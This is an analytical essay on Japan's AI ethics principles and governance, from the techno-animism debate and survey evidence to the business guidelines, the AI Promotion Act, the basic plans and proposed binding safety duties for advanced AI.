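The Japanese word is *kyōsei*, which can mean living together or, in biology, symbiosis. The English version of the 2017 draft translates it as living "in harmony with AI networks", which sounds more philosophical than the original. Japanese officials also use *kyōsei* for policies on including older and disabled people in society. Kureha points out that applying the word to machines treats them a little like living things, so the choice is not quite neutral. But MIC's experts applied it to networks, which are much harder to imagine as friends than a robot character like Astro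 Boy is.

The Cabinet Office's council instead wrote in the Social Principles that people should master AI "as a tool". MIC's 2019 comparison table sets the two passages side by side in its row on human-centred values. The two parts of government used different images in the same year, although many of the same experts advised both. A deep cultural belief should have produced more agreement between them.

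The other main piece of evidence is the last article of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence's 2017 guidelines, which would hold AI itself to the society's ethics. *The Development of AI Ethics in Japan* calls this article unique among the Japanese and foreign codes of the time. Wright thinks it implies that the line between people and AI as ethical subjects is porous and will eventually disappear, an idea that AI researchers often present as typically Japanese.

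The article has partly American origins. When the society announced the guidelines, it mentioned both Astro Boy and Isaac Asimov, the American science fiction writer whose robots must obey three laws. Gal, whom Wright cites, notes that Asimov's work influenced the robot laws in Tezuka's manga. The committee of nine also included a science fiction novelist, Taiyo Fujii, which perhaps makes an article about future machines less surprising.

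The last article also gives limited support to the idea that the Japanese prefer coexistence to control, because it makes an AI's place in society conditional on obeying rules that people wrote. In an earlier article, the society asks its members to recognise their responsibility for controlling AI and to pay constant attention to its safety and controllability.

None of the government's three main texts adopts the unusual Japanese idea of a duty for AI itself. The drafters knew of the society's article on it, since several members of the society's committee also worked on MIC's guidelines and officials copied the article into the 2019 table.

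### What people tell researchers about robots

In one of the best-known comparisons, published in 2007, Christoph Bartneck and colleagues gave 467 people in China, Germany, Japan, Mexico, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and the United States a 14-item questionnaire on negative attitudes to robots, covering interaction with them, their influence on society and their emotions. The Americans were the most positive, and the Japanese were less positive than the stereotype suggests.

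Karl MacDorman and colleagues (2009) compared attitudes to robots among staff at one American and one Japanese university. In a questionnaire, the Japanese staff were more favourable to robots. The researchers also used an implicit association test, which timed how quickly people sorted words and pictures. Someone who sorts faster when robots share a key with pleasant words than when they share one with unpleasant words probably has a good opinion of robots, whatever they say in a questionnaire. The two groups did not differ on this test. The researchers suspected that some people wanted to seem fonder of robots than they were.

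Two other studies support the same conclusion. Tatsuya Nomura and colleagues (2008) found that American and South Korean students had both good and bad images of robots, while Japanese students had no strong image of either kind. Kerstin Haring and colleagues (2014) found that Japanese and European students were similarly positive about robots.

The evidence for techno-animism is stronger on whether Japanese people see souls in objects. Japanese students were more likely than British and Irish students to agree that both living and lifeless things have a life or soul, and more likely than American students to think that an object can have one. Kureha therefore separates seeing a soul in a machine from being friendly to it, two attitudes that supporters of techno-animism usually combine. Someone who hits a faulty television treats it as alive without being kind to it, and in Japanese folklore,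 old tools that acquire souls may curse their owners. Kureha concludes that the evidence partly supports seeing souls in machines as a Japanese trait, but not friendliness towards them, which is the attitude that matters for partnership.

These studies have several weaknesses, which should make both sides cautious:

- Bartneck's team recruited about half of its participants through online communities of Aibo fans. Students and university staff are not typical of their countries either.
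- A translated question may not have quite the same force in another language. Japanese respondents also tend to choose the middle of a scale more often than Americans, which might make real enthusiasm look like indifference.
- "Robot" can mean a factory arm, a toy dog or a humanlike machine. Haring's team found that the Japanese liked humanlike robots more than the Europeans did. But in a 2017 study by Hiroko Kamide and Tatsuo Arai, Americans felt more comfortable with such robots than the Japanese did.
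- Psychologists disagree about how well implicit association tests measure attitudes.

These problems could hide a real difference, but they are not evidence that one exists. Even a perfect survey about robots would reveal little about attitudes to a program that ranks job applicants, since the program has no face and applicants may never notice it.

In a more recent survey, from 2025, the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned or more excited. Half of Americans were mainly concerned, compared with 16 percent of South Koreans, and Japan fell in between. This confirms that worry is more common in the United States. But Gal places the policy of South Korea, the least worried of the three, near the tool end of the scale, so people do not seem to need to see machines as partners to be calm about them.

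Japanese opinion of AI also depends on the service. In the Cabinet Office's 2025 survey, hope outweighed worry about AI in medical treatment but not in transport. People seem to be judging particular uses of AI rather than expressing a general affection for machines.

### How old is the tradition?

Gygi, in *Robot Companions* (2018), calls techno-animism "a belief about belief", meaning it describes what scholars think the Japanese believe. The supposedly ancient nature religion behind it may be largely a modern idea. Historians know very little about early Shinto. According to Gygi, the picture of it as a peaceful faith in which all beings are equal comes from a group of Japanese intellectuals who wrote between the 1970s and the 1990s.

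Some of the standard examples also seem to be weaker evidence for animism on closer inspection. Several scholars have cited a robot priest at a cemetery in Yokohama as a case of Shinto animism. But the machine represented a Buddhist monk, and the people behind it told a journalist that it never forgot an anniversary and that families got the service free. In the early 1980s, many factories held ceremonies to consecrate new robots, but they stopped as robots became common. If workers had believed that every robot had a spirit, they would have had the same reason to hold ceremonies for later robots.

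The supposed tradition of living in harmony with nature is doubtful too. Kureha cites historians who found that, before industrialisation, people in Japan twice cut down so much forest that they faced a crisis. The shogun's government and the villages then restricted felling and planted trees, for practical reasons. Kureha also suggests a less spiritual reason why industrial robots arrived smoothly in the 1980s, which is that Japanese workers had jobs for life and so had little to fear from robots.

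The historian Yulia Frumer, whom Wright cites against techno-animism, examined in a 2018 article how ideas about cognition and emotion shaped Japanese work on humanoid robots. Such history offers an alternative explanation to ancient belief, because engineers who study which machines frighten people can learn to build ones that don't. The friendliness of Japanese robots may therefore result from engineers' design choices as much as it motivates them.

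The anthropologist Jennifer Robertson has taken both sides of the argument. In a 2010 article, Robertson described robots as "living things within the Shinto universe". Gygi criticises this passage for assuming an unbroken ancient belief. In an interview on CaMP Anthropology, Robertson gives an early example of such thinking, a machine that the biologist Makoto Nishimura built in 1928. According to Robertson, Nishimura and later scientists placed robots and people in one "network of animate entities".

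Robertson's later work is mainly about power. Interviews with Japanese roboticists showed Robertson that they often built conventional ideas about men's and women's work into their robots without noticing. When Robertson raised the subject of women's employment, some cut the conversation short by calling it a Western way of thinking. The city of Nanto gave a family register to Paro, a therapeutic robot seal, with its Japanese inventor as the father, whereas foreigners who have lived in Japan for decades cannot have their own register unless they become citizens.

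Paro's register bears on whether the Japanese treat robots as partners, because it suggests that officials were ready to welcome a machine into the national family while keeping some people out. Gygi connects this to labour policy, since care robots could reduce the need for foreign nurses. The Society for East Asian Anthropology reports that other researchers have similar concerns, including the high share of men among robotics engineers and the large number of robots they design to look female.

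### What the defenders can reply

Sakura accepts that surveys have not confirmed a special Japanese attachment to robots and that a few have found slightly more dislike in Japan than in the West. A defender of the animism explanation could reply that animism is mostly unconscious, so people may deny that a robot is a companion and still treat it as one, which is why Sakura studied pictures.

This reply is weakened by the fact that unconscious animism appears to be universal. In a 1944 American experiment, people saw moving triangles and circles as living characters. Later research found that people treat computers like social partners. The only comparison of Japan and the United States on an unconscious measure found no difference. The evidence that Japan is distinctive is therefore strongest for conscious beliefs about souls, which is where it helps the defender's argument least.

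Nakada (2019), in *Robots seen from the perspectives of Japanese culture, philosophy, ethics and aida*, acknowledges that the autonomy and responsibility of robots are not "hot" topics in Japan, but argues that it would be superficial to conclude that the country has little robot ethics. Japanese discussions often have other starting points, such as the relations between people. The philosopher David Gunkel likewise warns Western experts against treating their own view of robots as universal. A set of British robotics principles, for example, defines robots simply as tools, which may seem obvious in Britain and less so elsewhere. Both are right that a debate may seem to be missing only because a foreign observer was looking for a familiar one, but someone must still be responsible when a robot injures a patient, whatever the local philosophy.

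Others defend techno-animism as useful. The final report of the project that funded Sakura's study, in the research database KAKEN, concludes that seeing machines as lifelike, and not as adversaries, can help people and AI live together. It leaves open whether the attitude is unique to Japan. This claim is more modest than the usual one and may be true, but Kureha doubts the benefits. In one study, children who saw a robot as humanlike abused it anyway. A company could also exploit its customers' affection by telling them their robot "needs" an expensive accessory.

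### A cause of policy or a way of selling it

Governments and companies have good reasons to promote the idea that Japanese people love robots, even if it is not true. The American Interest's *Robots of the Rising Sun* (2010) reports that the economy ministry expected Japan's robot industry to dominate the world market this century, as its car industry had earlier. A national reputation for living well with robots is good advertising for such an industry. The anthropologist Hirofumi Katsuno, whom Gygi quotes, describes humanoid robots as an "invented tradition" that officials and companies use to try to renew Japan's image. Gray (2026) cites similar findings, including evidence that roboticists build stories of Japanese uniqueness to support their work.

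The reasons people gave during drafting are one way to tell whether animism shaped Japan's approach or was only used to promote it. If animism had influenced the Social Principles council's decision to delete the sentence on human intervention, someone might have defended the machine as a trustworthy partner. Hiroaki Kitano instead made an argument about performance that was not distinctively Japanese.

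Animism is also an unlikely explanation because the drafters tended to combine foreign principles. One of Wright's interviewees, who had worked on the Social Principles, concluded that the result contained no specifically Japanese values. The only "uniquely Japanese" principle this person remembered was the abandoned ban on military AI, which came from the postwar constitution rather than Shinto.

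Another interviewee, from MIC's conference, did think the idea of an "AI network society" reflected a Japanese way of thinking, one that separates subject and object less sharply than Western thought does and so sees people and AI as interdependent. This is the most direct testimony for the cultural explanation. But the phrase more likely came from MIC's rivalry with other ministries, and it may have appealed to the philosopher and the telecommunications official for different reasons.

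The officials who wrote AI principles used the national image much less than the promoters of robots did. Distinctiveness helps to sell robots, but the officials were proposing an international standard, which has to look as if it could have come from any country. They wanted to persuade the G7 and the OECD, and a text about spirits in machines would have made that hard.

Even an invented tradition can influence people who grow up with it. Many Japanese roboticists keep a figure of Astro Boy in their offices. In an interview for the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *Advancing AI Ethics in Japan*, Arisa Ema said that comics and animation in which robots are part of society had led to unusual discussions of AI. One was about a system that gave new performances in the voice of Hibari Misora, a singer who had died 30 years earlier. Popular culture probably influenced which cases the experts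 imagined. MIC's 2016 scenarios included a singing robot dog and a copy of a dead person.

Animism had less influence on what MIC's experts recommended. When they imagined stray robots demanding the vote, they suggested restricting the development of AI that might rebel, rather than welcoming it as a new partner. The Utilization Guidelines also treated affection for machines as a risk, warning owners against growing so attached to a pet robot that they told it secrets.

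A case from the anthropologist Akinori Kubo's research with Aibo owners suggests that this caution was justified. At a meeting of owners, one of the robot dogs pushed its head through a paper screen and tore it. The developers would have blamed a sensor that failed to detect the paper, but the owner attributed it to the dog's mischievous character. Gygi uses the story to argue that a machine seems most alive when it fails to do what people expect. This is harmless in a toy, but the owner of a care robot who mistakes a fault for personality may not report it.

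## What the guidelines changed

None of the texts was binding, so no court or inspector recorded who followed them. A company that tests its AI carefully may be following the Japanese principles, or it might have done the same without them. Evidence of the texts' influence has to come from dates, shared wording, surveys and participants' memories.

### Companies' own principles

Sony published AI ethics guidelines in September 2018, Fujitsu in March 2019, NEC in April and NTT Data in May. The Cabinet Office's council wanted businesses to write their own principles, but not all of these guidelines seem to have been a response to it. Sony's came out about three months before the council's public draft. NEC's appeared four days after the government adopted the Social Principles, so NEC must have started much earlier.

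The companies also helped to write the government's texts. Sony's Hiroaki Kitano was vice-chair of the Cabinet Office's council, and executives from Fujitsu, NEC and NTT Data belonged to the group that drafted MIC's 2017 guidelines. One of NEC's principles is "proper utilization", which was also the first heading in MIC's 2018 draft. NEC may have borrowed the term, or its people may have helped to choose it. The companies could also have drawn on foreign sources, since Sony had joined the Partnership on AI and Fujitsu belonged to AI4People, a European forum on AI ethics.

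Evidence of use is clearer for the AI Guidelines for Business, into which MIC and the economy ministry (METI) merged the earlier guidelines in 2024. LINE Yahoo, an internet company, consults the 2024 guidelines when it turns its general AI policy into internal rules, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI事業者ガイドライン、来年3月に更新版 AIエージェントの権限や停止の対策を体系化* (2026). An association of cloud providers used them to design a certificate for services that contain generative AI. For the certificate, an outside body checks whether the provider discloses which model it uses and whether it trains the model on customers' data.

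The same article reports that 81 percent of companies in a late 2025 survey had heard of the guidelines and 46 percent used them, up from 79 and 40 percent a year earlier. These figures probably overstate uptake, because MIC surveyed companies in five industry bodies, including associations for deep learning and AI governance, whose members have an obvious interest in the subject. The rise in use may also be due to chance. For its October 2024 survey, described in 総務省's *「AI事業者ガイドラインの普及・浸透及びAIガバナンスの取組状況等に関する実態把握調査」集計結果* (2024), the ministry approached only three bodies and aimed for about 50 replies. With a sample that small, chance could move a figure of 40 percent by about 14 points in either direction.

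In October 2026 the ministries began a much wider survey, covering 32 industry bodies and local governments. It should show more clearly how many ordinary companies use the guidelines, although "use" can mean anything from circulating a summary to redesigning a product.

### What the OECD and the G20 took from Japan

All three council members Wright interviewed for *The Development of AI Ethics in Japan* believed that the Japanese texts had helped set the international agenda and had influenced the OECD's 2019 recommendation in particular. MIC's conference made a similar claim in the Utilization Guidelines, writing that "Japan has led international discussions on the principles of AI". Both claims come from people who were assessing their own work and had reason to think well of it.

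The claim is most convincing about timing. Japan proposed international principles to the G7 in April 2016 and wanted the OECD to help, three years before the OECD adopted any. Ichikawa also dates Japan's involvement in the OECD's work to 2016. MIC and the OECD held a joint conference on AI policy in Paris in October 2017. Susumu Hirano, who had led the drafting of MIC's 2017 guidelines, then joined the expert group that prepared the OECD's text between September 2018 and February 2019.

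The case that Japan influenced the OECD's wording is weaker. The OECD's principles on transparency, safety and accountability resemble MIC's, but they also resemble the American lists that MIC's experts had consulted. Three of the Japanese ideas were more distinctive and would be better evidence, but none is among the OECD's five principles for trustworthy AI. MIC wanted AI systems from different makers to work together and suggested that trusted AI could supervise other AI, and the Cabinet Office's council warned against depending on a few types of AI.

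The OECD adopted its recommendation in May 2019, and MIC's conference finished the Utilization Guidelines in August, so only the guidelines' 2018 draft could have influenced the recommendation. By the time the final guidelines appeared, MIC's officials had copied passages from the OECD's text into their comparison table.

The G20 endorsed AI principles in June 2019, under Japan's presidency. Hosting probably mattered a good deal, because Japan could put the subject on the agenda and seek agreement from both the United States and China. But the G20 took its principles directly from the OECD, so any Japanese wording in them came through the OECD.

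Wright argues that the Japanese government cared less about the content of the principles than about contributing early and being seen to lead, especially by a domestic audience. The council's decision to drop the ban on military AI to help reach international agreement supports this. Persuading other countries to discuss a subject is still influence, even if they write the text.

Japan repeated the method in 2023, when it chaired the G7 and started the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced guiding principles and a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. By May 2024, 49 countries and regions had joined its group of supporters. According to Ichikawa, Japan cannot set standards through market power, as the United States can, or promote global standards, as the European Union does, so it looks for core principles that both can accept. This strategy has limits. Japan's delegation urged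 the Council of Europe, the continent's main human rights organisation, to choose non-binding rules on AI in 2021, but the Council adopted a treaty in 2024.

### The texts that followed

The Social Principles had their most visible influence on later Japanese policy. The government adopted them again in its June 2019 AI strategy, promising to remove obstacles to AI and expecting companies to follow the principles in return. The table compares the main texts since then.

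| Text | Link to the Social Principles | Advanced AI and loss of control | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| METI's governance guidelines (January 2022) | Meant to help companies put them into practice | General advice on managing AI risks | None |
| AI Guidelines for Business (2024–2026) | Adopt their three values | A section on advanced AI from 2024; AI agents and unintended autonomous actions from 2026 | None |
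| AI Promotion Act (2025) | Through a resolution the upper house attached | No specific duties | The government can investigate and advise, but the Act has no penalties |
| First AI Basic Plan (December 2025) | Names them in its first principle | More staff for testing AI models; loss of control is not on its list of risks | Commits ministries, not companies |
| Second AI Basic Plan (July 2026) | Names them and orders a review of them | Chains of malfunctions, autonomous cyberattacks, control functions built into AI | Commits ministries, not companies |

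These citations show continuity but not necessarily influence, since a minister can cite the Social Principles at the start of a plan and ignore them in the rest. Ichikawa counted the sentences about governance in several AI strategies and found that they made up only 2.5 percent of Japan's 2022 strategy, compared with 24 percent of Britain's and 65 percent of an EU white paper. The comparison is rough, because the EU wrote its paper largely to prepare for regulation. But three years after the government adopted the principles, they had hardly affected the focus of its main strategy.

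### Guidelines for businesses

METI took the lead after 2019 and shifted the focus from the values the councils had written about to procedures, such as how a company should analyse its risks, set goals and check the results. In 2023, after ChatGPT had made the risks of generative AI a public issue, the government's AI Strategy Council told METI and MIC to merge their guidelines. In a joint overview, the ministries list the three texts they combined: MIC's 2017 guidelines (still officially a draft), MIC's 2019 guidelines and METI's 2022 guidelines.

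The merged guidelines appeared on 19 April 2024, and the ministries have revised them three times. In version 1.2, dated 31 March 2026, the ministries defined AI agents as systems that sense their environment and act autonomously to reach a goal. They warned that agents might act in unintended ways, and recommended involving human judgment and giving each agent only the access it needs.

On 30 October 2026, officials admitted to MIC's expert panel that this advice was basic and poorly organised. They proposed dividing the work among developers, providers and users. If a small travel agency used an AI agent to book and cancel hotel rooms, for example, the developer would build in a "circuit breaker" that stops the agent when it behaves abnormally. The provider would restrict the tools the agent can use, monitor the whole service and add a function that asks for approval. The agency would decide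 which bookings a person must approve and who stops the agent if something goes wrong.

This is a large improvement on the 2017 draft, in which MIC's experts did not say who should do what. It is also directly linked to that draft because Hirano chairs the panel. For robots and other machines, the officials suggested emergency stop buttons and safety devices that work independently of the software. The 2019 guidelines included a similar idea, a kill switch.

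The proposal may still be too demanding for small users. The travel agency would also have to check the agent's logs regularly, train its staff and plan how to pass problems on, though it may not employ anyone who understands the logs. The officials asked the panel whether any of the measures would be too difficult. They plan to publish the new version in late March 2027.

### A law without penalties

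In February 2024 a team from the governing Liberal Democratic Party outlined a bill that would have required developers of advanced AI to notify and report to the government. Ichikawa suggests that the party mainly wanted to avoid Japan being criticized for inadequate laws if advanced AI caused problems elsewhere.

The government chose a weaker law. The *Interim Report* of the AI Strategic Council and AI Institutional Study Group recommended that legislators regulate only where they could not expect companies to act voluntarily. The study group thought Japanese companies took compliance so seriously that new rules might make them hesitate unnecessarily over research and new services. The principles had not reassured the public. In a survey the group reported, only 13 percent of people thought they could use AI safely under existing rules, while 77 percent thought AI needed regulation.

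The AI Promotion Act became law in June 2025 and took full effect on 1 September. One Asia Lawyers Group, a law firm, points out in an August 2026 newsletter that only one of the Act's 28 articles is really addressed to companies, and that the Act has no penalties. The Act created a headquarters under the prime minister to plan AI policy. Article 16 lets the government study cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and then give companies guidance and advice.

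Ichikawa's summary of the Act's basic concepts covers competitiveness, research, national security, transparency and international cooperation, but not human dignity, the first value in the Social Principles. The upper house instead included dignity in its resolution, which may influence ministers but gives a person harmed by AI no right to sue a company for violating it.

### Two basic plans in seven months

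The Act requires the cabinet to adopt a plan for AI. The Japanese cabinet's *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2025), adopted on 23 December, aims to make Japan "the most AI-friendly country in the world". It lists risks from false outputs and discrimination to cyberattacks, but doesn't mention that people might lose control of an AI system. Its most useful measure for advanced AI was to double the staff of the AI Safety Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models. The cabinet used Britain's AI Security Institute, which has about 200 people, as its benchmark.

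Less than seven months later, on 14 July 2026, the cabinet replaced it with *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan*, mainly because AI agents had spread quickly. The new plan warns that chains of malfunctions could cause large failures, a danger MIC's experts had described in 2016. It also calls for technical standards that build control functions into AI models.

A footnote lists three ways for people to remain responsible. The EU's expert group had used the terms for two of them, a human "in the loop" and a human "on the loop", in 2019. The third is a human "in the lead", who uses AI as a tool and keeps the initiative. The cabinet describes these as ideas under discussion and does not choose between them.

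The plan also mentions "AI creating AI", but as a technical advance, not a risk. The cabinet did not ask whether people could still understand and correct systems that other systems had built, a longer-term problem that the Asilomar participants raised in 2017.

The most important passage for the Social Principles requires the Cabinet Office to reconsider what form they should take in a society organised around AI, including which judgments people should remain responsible for. The 2019 council had left that last question to whoever used the AI.

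### Wright's charge of ethics-washing

Wright accuses the Japanese government of "ethics-washing on a national scale". Ethics-washing is when governments or companies adopt ethical principles to look responsible while avoiding or delaying regulation. Wright read official reports and policy documents from 2014 to 2023, and in 2021 interviewed three experts from the councils in English for about an hour each.

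Wright's argument is mainly about inequality. The Social Principles describe a future society that has overcome gender barriers, but few women helped write them, and Wright estimates that men made up about 95 percent of MIC's conference. All nine programme managers of the government's Moonshot research programme were Japanese men. Wright argues that officials presented ethical problems as side effects of future technology, and so did not have to deal with existing discrimination.

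The AI society's guidelines fit this argument well. They began with a complaint about sexism in the dispute over the robot maid, but became an exercise in public relations. According to the blog post that announced them, one committee member wanted to reassure the public that researchers "are not mad scientists". The society also told its members that it had no immediate plan to check research against the guidelines.

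Wright gives good evidence of what the documents contain and who wrote them, but much weaker evidence of their effects. All three interviewees had helped to write the principles, and none represented the people AI might harm or the companies that were supposed to change. Wright did not compare how AI systems treated women, or women's share of jobs in the field, before and after 2019. The principles may have left inequality unchanged, but a count of committee members cannot show whether they did.

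The charge is also unfair in implying pretence, because MIC's conference stated openly that its 2017 draft was not a step towards regulation. It is also unclear whether the principles delayed a law. The EU's AI Act, the first comprehensive law of its kind, did not come into force until August 2024, and Japanese legislators faced little public pressure to act before ChatGPT's release.

Later events support Wright more on inequality than on delay. The binding duties the government is now considering concern cyberattacks, terrorism and dangerous malfunctions, and fairness in hiring would remain a matter for guidelines and existing laws. Under those laws, an employer may not reject a woman because of her sex, whether a manager or a program makes the decision. But Japan's rules on indirect discrimination cover only a few listed practices, such as height requirements, and probably would not cover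 a program that marks down career breaks. The Social Principles called for fairness in this kind of case, and seven years later no ministry has made that a duty.

### Is soft law really faster?

Hiroki Habuka, a lawyer who worked on METI's governance reports and later moved to Kyoto University, is among the best-known defenders of the Japanese approach, which METI called "agile governance". The government sets goals such as safety or privacy, companies choose how to meet them, and both revise their methods as the technology changes. A fixed rule about how to test a chatbot might be useless for an AI agent two years later. Habuka probably also helped with the AI Guidelines for Business, since Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications minutes from March 2024 list a working group member with that surname.

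The record since 2024 supports the claim that guidelines are easy to revise. The ministries published four versions in two years and added AI agents soon after companies began to use them widely. The EU took more than three years to pass its AI Act after the Commission proposed it, and would need new legislation to change most of it.

Guidelines are easier to revise only if somebody has the job of revising them, as MIC and METI now do. Officials could have revised the 2017 draft at any time but left it alone for almost seven years, and the Social Principles have not changed since 2019. Soft law is also not always quick to write. The first version of the business guidelines came out about 17 months after ChatGPT, while the AI Promotion Act took about 16 months from the party's first outline to becoming law.

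Another argument is that Japanese companies follow official guidance without the threat of punishment, but the government has since found exceptions. In November 2026 a Cabinet Office working group disclosed that some companies had refused to cooperate with an inquiry under Article 16 of the AI Promotion Act. The working group did not name the companies or describe the inquiry. Even a few refusals matter, because the government cannot assess a dangerous model if its developer will not share information. The refusals also meet the study group's own condition for regulation, which is that voluntary action has failed.

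### The proposal for binding duties

The working group's outline of 18 November 2026 would require providers of highly capable AI to take safety measures and report serious harm. It covers AI that criminals could use for cyberattacks or chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive attacks, and AI that causes serious disruption by behaving unexpectedly. Foreign companies would have the same duties if enough people in Japan used their services.

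The government could not punish a company just for neglecting its safety measures. It could demand a report and tell the company what to do, and would impose a penalty only if the company refused. This gives a careless company a chance to correct its mistake, but the penalty may come too late if someone has already used a model to help attack a hospital's computers.

The companies the group consulted disagreed about how strict the rules should be. Anthropic's Japanese branch called voluntary efforts insufficient and supported binding rules for the most advanced developers. Google opposed any duties before release and wanted any reporting duty limited to incidents that had caused serious harm in Japan. SB Intuitions, a Japanese developer, worried that domestic companies would bear the whole burden if the law did not cover foreign ones.

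The outline includes no fines and no date for a bill, and the Japanese group still has to choose how capable an AI must be before the duties apply. EU law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took at least 10²⁵ calculations, and allows fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide sales or 15 million euros.

It would also apply only to companies that provide AI services, so a developer that used a powerful new model inside its own laboratory would probably have no duties under it until the model's release. MIC's experts similarly exempted closed laboratories in 2017.
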